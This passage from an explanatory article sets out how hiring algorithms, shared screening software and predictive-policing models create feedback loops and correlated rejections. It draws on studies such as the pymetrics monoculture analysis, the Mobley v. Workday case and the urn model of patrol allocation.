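where n is the number of people in the data and q is the share of them who have the degree. In this invented example, the data start with 2,500 people, of whom 100 studied philosophy. The algorithm then interviews 300 more philosophers, who do exactly as well as it predicted.

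| Applicant | Predicted chance | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher, at the start | 20% | 19 | 39 |
| Anyone else, at the start | 35% | 1 | 36 |
| Philosopher, after 300 more interviews | 20% | 9 | 29 |
| Anyone else, after 300 more interviews | 35% | 2 | 37 |

At first the philosopher gets the interview despite a lower predicted chance, because the algorithm gives a bonus to applicants it has little data on. Once the algorithm has enough data on philosophers, it stops favouring them. If they had done better than predicted, their predicted chance would have risen as the bonus shrank, and they would have kept getting interviews on merit.

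The bonus therefore differs from a quota. Li and colleagues also tested the standard algorithm with a quota that required interviewees to have the same racial make-up as the applicants. Only about 10% of the applicants it chose would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' rate. Applications arrive continuously, and the quota made the algorithm take about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100, whether that batch contained several strong candidates or none.

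Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the bonus algorithm lowered the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 24% to 14%, still higher than among the applicants recruiters chose. The success rate fell slightly. The Asian share rose most, from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants were the largest group in the data, so being Asian had reduced their bonuses. Without that information, their less common degrees and jobs earned them larger bonuses.

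Sixteen months of real data were too few to show either algorithm learning much, so Li and colleagues ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily became stronger during 2018. The bonus algorithm adjusted quickly, but the standard algorithm adjusted much later. It selected hardly any Black applicants for interviews and so produced little data that could correct its predictions, an example of a model loop.

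### Judging people nobody interviewed

Many of the people the algorithms chose never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated the algorithms' success rates in three ways.

They began with applicants the company had interviewed. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters' preferences, then used it and the standard algorithm to each select the better half of the interviewees. Where the two selections differed, the company had hired 17% of the standard algorithm's picks and 7% of the imitation model's. The bonus algorithm did about as well as the standard one. But this comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, whose main skill might be rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview.

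The estimates in the table come from reweighting, which uses interviewed applicants to represent similar applicants who were turned away. Suppose an algorithm picks 100 applicants with common backgrounds and 100 with unusual ones. Recruiters interviewed 50 applicants with common backgrounds and hired 20, and interviewed 10 with unusual backgrounds and hired 2. The raw success rate is 22 out of 60, or 37%. But each interviewee with a common background represents 2 applicants, and each with an unusual background represents 10. The estimate for all 200 is 20 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 60 hires, or 30%.

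Reweighting goes wrong if the recruiters noticed something about applicants that the data leave out. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely because recruiters saw little beyond the same standard form. They could also test for it, because applicants were assigned to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting talent, the few applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews, but they did no better.

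The random assignment also allowed a test on marginal applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those with above-average scores from the bonus algorithm and 6.3% of the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small enough to be chance, as is the corresponding difference for the standard algorithm. The results were clearest on race, with Black or Hispanic applicants making up only 4.5% of the marginal applicants whom the standard algorithm favoured, compared with 13.9% of those it did not favour.

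A hire is also a flawed measure of quality, because biased interviewers may turn down good people. The company had performance ratings for only a few hundred workers, and among them the recruiters' favourites did, if anything, worse than others. The study measures hiring decisions but not pay. The gains also might not carry over if many employers shared the same screening software, or if every employer explored, since they would then compete for the same overlooked people.

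### Jobs that reveal success and jobs that reveal failure

Suppose two applicants are almost equally promising, but only one gets the job. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) shows mathematically that the other applicant's prospects depend on whether employers learn mainly from workers' successes or from their failures.

In the simplest model, an employer has one job and must choose between two workers, here called Alice and Beth. Each is either good or bad at the job, and nobody knows which, not even the workers. The employer thinks Alice is very slightly more likely to be good. It learns about a worker only while she is doing the job, and it has a fallback if neither seems worth employing. A worker's lifetime payoff is the share of her career she spends in the job, with later years counting for less. Someone who always has the job gets a payoff of 1. The discount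 rate is how quickly later years lose weight.

In some jobs, good workers occasionally have a visible success and bad workers never do. Scientific research and high-stakes sales are examples. Alice gets the job, but each month without a success makes the employer think a little less of her. Once its opinion of her has dropped to its opinion of Beth, it divides the work equally between them. If good workers' successes arrive at rate λ, Alice's head start lasts for

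(1/λ) × ln[ pA(1 − pB) / ((1 − pA)pB) ],

where pA and pB are the two women's chances of being good. Take a discount rate of 5% a year and successes arriving at nine times that rate, which is one every 2.2 years on average. If Alice's chance is 51% and Beth's is 50%, the head start lasts 32 days, and there is only a 2% chance that Alice has a success in that time. If Alice's chance is 50.1%, it lasts about three days. As the initial preference shrinks, so does the gap in lifetime payoffs.

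In other jobs, bad workers occasionally have a visible failure and good workers never do. Bardhi and colleagues' examples include airline pilots, prison guards and surgeons doing routine operations. In these jobs, every month without a failure raises the employer's opinion of Alice, so the employer has no reason to try Beth until Alice fails. Suppose each woman has a 50% chance of being good, give or take a tiny difference, and a bad worker's failures occur at a rate nine times the discount rate.

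- Alice has a 50% chance of being good, in which case she keeps the job for life and gets 1.
- If she is bad, she keeps it until her first failure. That is worth 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1.
- Her expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.
- Beth gets a chance only if Alice is bad, which has a probability of 0.5. Waiting for Alice to fail reduces the value of that chance to 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 of what it would be today.
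- Once Beth has the job, she can expect the same 0.55 that Alice could. Her expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.25.

Beth gets less than half as much as Alice, however small the difference between them. Detecting failures faster helps only a little. Even if the employer could spot a bad worker instantly, Beth would still get only half as much as Alice, because she never gets a chance if Alice is good.

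The same thing happens if the two women are identical and the employer wrongly believes that one is slightly better. A very small bias in a hiring score could therefore produce a large gap, even if no later decision is biased. In the accumulation formula, this would be a single year of bias followed by persistence close to 1.

The employer in the model already takes the value of learning into account and still prefers to keep Alice. So exploration for the employer's own benefit would not help Beth, and neither would pressure from more profitable competitors. Hiding the workers' groups from the employer would help her, and the employer would lose almost nothing, since it would then choose at random between two nearly equal people. A pass-or-fail interview would help less, because Beth gets the job first only if she passes and Alice fails, which happens at most a quarter of the time when the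 interview is nearly perfect.

Bardhi and colleagues extend the model to a market with many employers and more workers than jobs. In failure-based work, the gap grows as jobs become scarcer, because everyone in the favoured group gets a turn before anyone in the other group does. They also argue that a temporary rule favouring the disadvantaged group could have a permanent effect in such jobs, if it lasted just long enough for employers to regard the groups as equal.

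### Why lower wages don't help Beth

Beth could not solve this problem by offering to work for less. A simplified version of the wage model, with invented numbers, shows why. There are 100 jobs, 100 workers like Alice and 100 like Beth. A good worker is worth $100 a day to an employer and a bad one nothing, so an untried worker is worth $50 on average.

Employers hire from Alice's group first. Equally promising people are waiting to replace its members, so wages start at the minimum, taken here as zero, and both groups earn the same. Then half of the 50 bad workers fail and lose their jobs. Of the 75 who remain, 50 are good, so each is now worth about $67 a day. An employer can still hire an untried worker worth $50, so it will pay up to about $17 a day for a worker with a clean record. The 25 vacancies go to Beth's group at the minimum wage. Average earnings are now $12.50 a day in Alice's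 group and zero in Beth's.

Alice's group gains because a good record raises a worker's pay, while a bad one can't push pay below zero. Beth's group hasn't had the chance to build records, and those who are hired start at the bottom. In the full model, the wage gap widens for a substantial part of workers' careers before it narrows. If there are more good workers than jobs, the earnings gap never closes.

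Beth could even offer to pay for a job, but Alice would gain just as much from a first job and can match the offer. The bidding makes employers richer without changing who gets hired first.

These are predictions, and nobody has yet tested the central one by comparing success-based and failure-based occupations. Bardhi and colleagues cite research on American high-school graduates that found small racial wage gaps at the start of careers and wider ones later, but other explanations also fit that pattern. The model also assumes that good workers never fail. If they sometimes do, the proof that a gap remains needs an extra condition. With the numbers used for Alice and Beth, that condition holds only if bad workers fail more than 81 times as often as good ones. Simulations suggest that the gap also remains in less extreme cases.

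### An experiment with first jobs

If a missing record holds people like Beth back, giving them one should help. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013) tested this on oDesk, an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers around the world. Employers publicly rate each worker from one to five.

Pallais argues that employers hire too few newcomers because hiring one reveals information about the worker's ability that benefits somebody else. An employer who tries out a beginner has to explain the job and risks getting bad work. If the beginner does well, the rating is public, and other employers bid up the worker's wage. The beginner would be willing to pay for the opportunity but can't, because oDesk doesn't allow negative wages.

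For the experiment, Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs, and 3,767 people applied asking for $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired 952 of them at random, rated their work and followed all the applicants through oDesk's records. Half of those hired got only a rating and a bland comment. The other half could also get a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four.

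Among people who had never had an oDesk job, 12% of those Pallais did not hire found work on the site in the next two months. Average earnings across everyone not hired, including those who earned nothing, were $10. Of the newcomers Pallais hired and gave a bland comment, 30% found further work, and average earnings were $27. These figures exclude the experimental job.

The timing suggests that the rating made the difference. During the week of the job, other employers could see that the workers had been hired but couldn't yet see a rating, and the workers were no more likely than the comparison group to get other work. They became more likely to get it as soon as the ratings appeared. The workers are also unlikely to have learned much from ten hours of typing.

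One more ordinary rating had no measurable benefit for experienced workers, presumably because employers already knew enough about them. A detailed comment raised their average earnings over two months from $101 to $187. But extra information hurt some workers. Among those who scored four or five, revealing that a worker had met the deadline raised earnings by $24, while revealing a missed deadline lowered them by $35.

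The benefit did not fade during the six months Pallais tracked. For newcomers and experienced workers together, getting one of the jobs raised total earnings by about $20 after two months and $66 after six, an average of about $10 a month over the first two months and $11 over all six. The newly rated workers could have taken jobs from others, so Pallais compared types of work that the experiment affected more with those it affected less. Employment rose and wages fell in the more affected types, and Pallais estimates that the overall benefits exceeded the costs. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

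The experiment follows more steps than most studies do, from a hiring decision to the new data it produces, and then to the next employers' decisions and the workers' earnings. But the sums of money are small, and nearly two-thirds of the workers lived in the Philippines. The experiment also did not test whether employers were biased against any group.

Ratings may do less to help people whom employers already avoid. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model by Che, Kim and Zhong in which a platform rates sellers without bias but learns about them only when somebody buys from them. If buyers avoid one group, the platform has fewer sales to learn from, so buyers learn less from a good rating for a member of that group and have more reason to keep avoiding it.

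### When people expect to be rejected

So far we have assumed that workers' abilities are fixed. But people decide whether to study or train partly based on whether they expect it to get them a better job. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show how an employer's low opinion of a group can discourage its members from training and so become true, even if the groups start out identical.

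In their model, people first decide whether to pay the cost of training, which is higher for some than for others. Employers can't see who has trained. They see only a person's group and an imperfect test result, and then decide whom to give a good job. A numerical version can use a test with three results:

- 40% of trained people get a high result and 60% a middling one;
- 25% of untrained people get a middling result and 75% a low one.

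An employer loses twice as much on an untrained worker as it gains on a trained one, so it accepts people only if they are at least two-thirds likely to have trained. People's training costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the good job, so if training raises a person's chance of getting the job by 40 percentage points, 40% of people will find it worthwhile.

The outcome then depends entirely on middling results, which either kind of person could get. The last column of the table shows one possible outcome of a demographic parity rule.

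| | Trusted group | Doubted group | Doubted group under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling results | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Low results | Rejected | Rejected | Two-thirds accepted |
| Chance of the job if trained | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Chance of the job if untrained | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Share who train | 75% | 40% | 25% |
| Share who get the job | 81% | 16% | 81% |

Without the rule, both opinions are correct. Three-quarters of the trusted group have trained, so a member with a middling result is 88% likely to be qualified. In the doubted group the figure is 62%, just short of the two-thirds that employers require. Its members know that a middling result will count against them, so fewer train, which keeps employers' opinion of the group low. An algorithm that learned from these employers' records would make the same predictions, and an audit would find them accurate.

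The rule can have two outcomes. In the good one, employers apply the same standard to both groups, and 75% of each group trains. This removes the difference between the groups, and employers would have no reason to bring it back if the rule ended. In the outcome shown in the table, employers still doubt one group and meet the rule by accepting many of its low results. Training then raises a group member's chance of being accepted by only 25 points, so fewer of them train than before. Coate and Loury call this patronising the group. In this example, it can last only if the doubted group is under about a quarter of the workforce, because otherwise employers would do better to accept fewer people from both groups.

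Coate and Loury conclude that rewarding workers directly for getting ahead would be a more reliable remedy than making employers promote them. Onuchic points out that the groups in the model do not compete, so if employers and the doubted group could move to the good outcome together, nobody in the trusted group would lose. Alice and Beth do compete, because only one of them can have the job.

There is less evidence for this channel than theory. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested the model in a laboratory. The experiment easily reproduced the good outcome of an affirmative-action rule but not the patronising one, because participants invested more than the theory predicted.

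The closest test in a real workplace comes from a French grocery chain. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016) used nearly random schedules that placed cashiers under different managers on different days. The cashiers were new recruits on six-month trial contracts at 34 stores, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017). The managers took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to detect attitudes that people may not admit to.

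On days with a biased manager, minority cashiers were absent more often, left earlier or stayed for less time after their shifts ended, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers' work did not change. This seems to be because biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. The cashiers were responding to a manager's behavior during a shift, whereas the workers in Coate and Loury's model decide years earlier whether to acquire a skill. The study therefore supports the general idea that bias can lower performance, but not the specific claim about training.

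It also shows how bias can get into data that look objective. Averaged over all days, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well, but minority cashiers did significantly better under unbiased managers. A hiring algorithm trained on the average scanning speeds would rate the two groups equally, and so would underrate the minority applicants.

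## One scoring system used everywhere

A wrong rejection does less harm if the next employer judges the applicant afresh. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they judge independently, the chance of being rejected by all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If they all use the same score and cut-off, they reject the same people, so half of all applicants are rejected by all ten.

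Real employers fall in between. Even without shared software, they partly agree because some applicants are stronger than others. Suppose half of all applicants have a 70% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 30% chance. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, but 14 people in 1,000 now get ten rejections from ten employers. So shared software is only one possible explanation when the same people keep getting rejected.

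When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Lenders' use of credit-bureau scores is a familiar example, and hiring software may be becoming another.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours.

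The case rests on disparate impact, a legal theory covering practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools harm Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday denies this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools only compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for, and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

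The two sides also disagree about whether this is one scoring system. The plaintiffs are challenging three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. If so, the same person could score well for one job and badly for another, and Workday's customers would fall between the two extremes of the ten-employer example.

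No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and the rulings so far concern only which claims can go ahead. The court rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate and that it was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of employers, since they had plausibly handed over some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 pursue the age claim as a group. She reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages older people, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations.

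In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that Workday's software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as medical leave. She dismissed an Asian American applicant's claim of racial bias because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July, she refused to let Workday appeal early against the ruling that federal age-bias law allows disparate-impact claims.

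In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, which Workday says could include millions of people. In November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. A hearing on both requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

Workday says that 112 of the employers the plaintiffs applied to had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same results from both groups, either rejection or silence. This comparison is sensible and bears directly on monoculture, but the plaintiffs are unrepresentative, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have had bad results everywhere. A better test would take everyone who applied to both kinds of employer and check whether rejections coincide more often among employers that use the feature.

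### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from another company, pymetrics, to follow applicants across employers. The records cover 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then recommends some applicants, and recruiters are unlikely to consider the rest.

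Most employers have their own models, but those models use much of the same information. Twelve of the pymetrics games are the same for every job, and the company reuses a person's results for 330 days. One bad session can therefore count against someone in every application that uses pymetrics for most of a year.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would be about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, about 21 (4%) got no recommendation. With independent decisions at the average rate, the expected number would be less than one.

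Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejection there was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of centralised assessment. But the earlier researchers had designed their applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. As the 70% and 30% example shows, such differences raise the rate of total rejection even when employers judge separately. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done well.

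The researchers also tested whether people could avoid total rejection by applying more widely. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its models, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person got at least 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for every job, they also simulated people applying for a limited number of positions that were popular with similar applicants. Simulated applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. In this case, sharing a vendor seems to make a job search longer without making it hopeless. The study doesn't follow people after the decisions, so it doesn't show how a longer search affects their earnings.

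### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers can also screen résumés with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that using models from different companies only partly restores independent judgement. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

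Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

| How 20 employers choose | Applicants with no interview anywhere |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | about 20% |
| All with the same ranking | 75% |

(The first and last figures follow from the arithmetic.)

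The gap between the first two rows overstates the problem. All the simulated employers were filling the same kind of job, and some résumés suit that job badly, so careful human recruiters would also agree on many rejections. The models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are more accurate, so their mistakes may be even more alike, but that needs testing.

### The same number of jobs

All these figures count people who fail a screening, not people without a job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that this makes monoculture look worse than it is. An employer with ten vacancies usually wants to fill all ten, so if its preferred applicants take jobs elsewhere, it goes further down its list. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share a score. In the ten-employer example,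 independent judgement gets 999 people in 1,000 into work only if there are enough jobs for all of them.

But a shared score could still affect who is out of work, and for how long. Suppose 20 people compete for 10 jobs that each last a year. If employers choose at random every year, only about 1 person in 1,000 will go ten years without a job. If they all hire by the same score, and it never changes, the same ten people work every year and the other ten never do. The unemployment rate is 50% in both cases, so it wouldn't show that lifetime earnings would be far more unequal under the shared score.

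Hedden and Raghavan doubt that real scores would be so rigid. A useful score reflects recent performance and new qualifications, so people can move up. Separate systems can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates Ann, Bo, Cy and another ranks them Cy, Bo, Ann. Each employer has one job to fill, so Bo gets neither. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, Bo still gets neither job.

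Hedden and Raghavan's point about recent performance could also work the other way, because a first job gives people a record that helps them get the next one. A score that rewards recent experience will therefore tend to favour whoever was hired last year. The people at the top of a shared ranking also get offers from many employers at once. Hedden and Raghavan note that this lets them choose the job they like best and may help them bargain for higher pay. The number of people without work would stay the same, but the income gap between them and everyone else could grow. Nobody has yet measured this over several years of hiring.

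### When a more accurate model gives worse results

A shared model may judge people better than any employer could alone. It would then make fewer mistakes, but each mistake would affect a person's chances with more employers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers could still end up with worse hires. Hedden and Raghavan summarise the 2021 paper's theoretical model, in which two employers each hire one person, choosing in a random order.

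A simplified version has one strong candidate and two equally weak ones. Each employer's own method ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A shared method is more accurate, ranking the strong candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

| Methods used | Each employer's chance of hiring the strong candidate | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
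| Both use their own | 44% | 88% |
| One switches to the shared method | 50.5% for the one that switches, 40.5% for the other | 91% |
| Both use the shared method | 42.5% | 85% |

Each employer has a better chance of hiring well with the shared method, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then do worse than if they had kept their own methods. When the employers judge separately, the second can often correct the first one's mistake, but when they share a ranking, a strong candidate placed last has no chance with either.

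The loss in this example is small, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that it is likely to be small in general. They cite a later result showing that when employers can choose freely among methods, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible total, and often much closer to the best. The case for separate judgement also depends on employers making different mistakes. Human recruiters share many biases, such as underrating people with foreign accents, so replacing them with one algorithm may reduce variety less than it seems.

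A shared model could also combine the information in the separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates. A single model that averaged every employer's estimate produced the best hires, and employers using their own estimates did almost as well. A shared model no more accurate than a single employer did worst. The averaging model may be impractical because someone would first have to collect every employer's estimate.

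Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that employers who share an algorithm will explore too little. Suppose an unusual type of candidate is good at the job, but there is a 20% chance that the first few hires do badly and an algorithm stops choosing people like them. If all employers share the algorithm, there is a 20% chance that they all stop hiring such people. If five employers learn separately, the chance that all five stop is only 0.03%. In the simulations, separate systems learned more about who was good than an ordinary shared one. Employers can't all hire the same person, so even a shared system has to try some less favoured candidates, but that did not fully close the gap. A shared system that pooled everyone's initial information learned about as much as the separate ones and made better hires.

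### Auditing one model or many

A shared model may also be easier to check and correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that with one model, hiring outcomes depend directly on a single ranking, whereas with many, they also depend on how the rankings interact and which employers hire first. If the vendor fixes a bias in the shared model, every employer using it benefits.

But someone has to be able to see the bias. Pymetrics gave researchers its data voluntarily. In June 2026, a judge ruled that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney–client privilege protects them, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

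An audit of a shared vendor can also miss bias by combining data from different jobs. US regulators' rule of thumb is that a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Across all its clients, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes this test. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the true number of failing positions could be higher.

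Auditing each employer or lender separately can also miss unfairness that appears only across firms. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) distinguishes between fairness at one firm and fairness across all the firms a person deals with. Suppose two lenders each approve half of the good borrowers in groups A and B, so both satisfy equal opportunity. They judge group A independently, using what they know about their own customers, and 75% of its good borrowers get a loan from at least one of them. For group B they have only the same credit score, so they approve the same people, and only 50% of its good borrowers get a loan. Finding that gap requires data that track the same people across lenders.

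## Predictive policing that learns from its own patrols

Just as a lender sees repayment only from the people it accepts, police discover many crimes, such as drug sales that nobody would have reported, only where they patrol. An area with more patrols can therefore build up a longer crime record than one with just as much crime but fewer patrols. If software then uses those records to choose the next patrols, it creates a model loop, in which past decisions determine the data for later ones.

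### How PredPol ranked places

PredPol was one of the first companies to sell software that forecasts where crimes will happen. By 2015, almost 60 US cities used its software, according to *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023). The software divided a city into squares 500 feet wide, called boxes, and ranked them by risk for every shift. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and had no data on race.

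Its formula came from research on earthquakes, which are often followed by aftershocks nearby. For each box,

risk today = background rate + the sum, over past crimes, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime).

The background rate is the box's long-run average. Each recent crime adds a temporary boost, because the burglar may come back or a broken lock may tempt somebody else. θ is the number of further crimes that one crime is expected to set off, and ω is the rate at which the boost fades. With invented values of 0.2 for θ and 0.1 for ω, a burglary raises a box's risk by 0.02 crimes a day at first and by 0.01 a week later. For about a week, a box with a background rate of 0.02 and a fresh burglary would outrank a quiet box with a background rate of 0.03.

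In the large US jurisdiction that Jabri studied, officers received the 24 highest-ranked boxes in each district every shift and patrolled them between calls. Any crime they recorded in a box could raise its next ranking.

### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2017) worked out the long-run effect of such a loop in a simplified case with one patrol and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the patrol to the area of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

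Suppose the two areas have the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more. The next ball added has a 60% chance of being red, so A's expected share of the balls is

(60 + 0.6) / 101 = 60%.

The expected share stays at 60% however long the process runs. Each area should get half the patrols, but the new data don't correct the old record. In the accumulation formula, this corresponds to a persistence of 1 with no new bias.

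In any single run, chance shifts the share before it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share follows a Beta distribution, a standard probability curve for proportions, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls, A's share will probably settle between 50% and 69%. With only 6 and 4, the likely range is 30% to 86%, and in about one run in four, the area that started with fewer balls ends up with more patrols.

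The result changes if crime differs at all between the areas. If a patrol finds a crime on 11% of days in A and 10% of days in B, A's share of patrols eventually reaches 100%, although a fair split would give it about 52%. Because patrols find slightly more crime in A, they add more balls for A, and those balls bring more patrols, which add still more balls.

The proof covers only the very long run. How fast patrols shift toward A depends on how long the police keep old records. If each area starts with 50 balls and the urn keeps them all, it takes roughly 7,000 recorded crimes for A's share to reach 60%. The shift is much faster if only recent records count. In the next table, the police divide each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's records only, so the ratio of A's patrols to B's grows by 10% a year when the rates are 11% in A and 10% in B.

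| A's share of patrols | Equal crime | A has slightly more crime | A has slightly more crime but a shorter record |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| After 10 years | 60% | 72% | 63% |
| After 25 years | 60% | 92% | 88% |
| After 50 years | 60% | 99% | 99% |
| Share that would match crime | 50% | 52% | 52% |

The last column shows that a runaway loop can reverse the original bias. Area A starts with too few patrols, overtakes B within five years and ends up with far too many.

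### Reports from the public

Most burglary victims report the crime themselves, wherever officers are patrolling, so their reports add balls to the urn that don't depend on past patrols. When both areas have the same amount of crime and residents report it equally often, these reports gradually pull the split back to 50%. When the areas have different amounts of crime, Ensign and colleagues find that reports weaken the loop but don't remove it.

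The next table applies their model to a case where area A has twice as much crime as area B, so patrols would match crime if 67% of them went to A. The first column compares the number of crimes the public reports with the number a patrol would find if it stayed in the area full time.

| Public reports for each crime a full-time patrol would find | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
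| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 68% |

The loop should therefore be strong for drug offences, which few people report, and weak for burglary and car theft. PredPol usually targeted crimes more like burglary and car theft. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), a record of an expert workshop, describes an early tool, based on earthquake research, that used calls and crime reports but not arrests.

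Public reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Akpinar and colleagues that simulated crime in Bogotá and used only victims' reports. The software predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the true amount of crime. Those districts would get too little protection, whereas the usual complaint about predictive policing is that it leads to too much policing.

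Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discards some of the crimes patrols discover. The chance of discarding a crime equals the chance that the patrol would have gone to that area. If two areas have equal crime, patrols are split 60–40 between them, and a patrol finds a crime on one day in ten, then 100 days of patrols work out as follows.

- In A, the patrol spends 60 days and finds 6 crimes. The police keep 40% of them, or 2.4.
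- In B, the patrol spends 40 days and finds 4 crimes. The police keep 60% of them, or 2.4.

Both areas add the same number of balls, so the split moves towards 50%. In the table on public reports, the same correction would bring every row to 67%. A police department could use the correction without access to the software's code, since it changes only the input data. But it depends on patrols finding crime at a rate that reflects how much there is. If officers search people more readily in one area, the extra finds count as extra crime.

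### Oakland's drug records

Ensign and colleagues built on a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016) that had made the loop well known. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug use actually happened by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents.

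Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of poorer, largely non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to the areas with many recorded arrests, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

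A biased starting record is enough to produce that result without feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that targeting a place would raise the crime recorded there by 20%, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then climbed further and further above the rate elsewhere. The simulation shows how the algorithm would respond to such an increase, but it doesn't test whether targeting causes one of that size.

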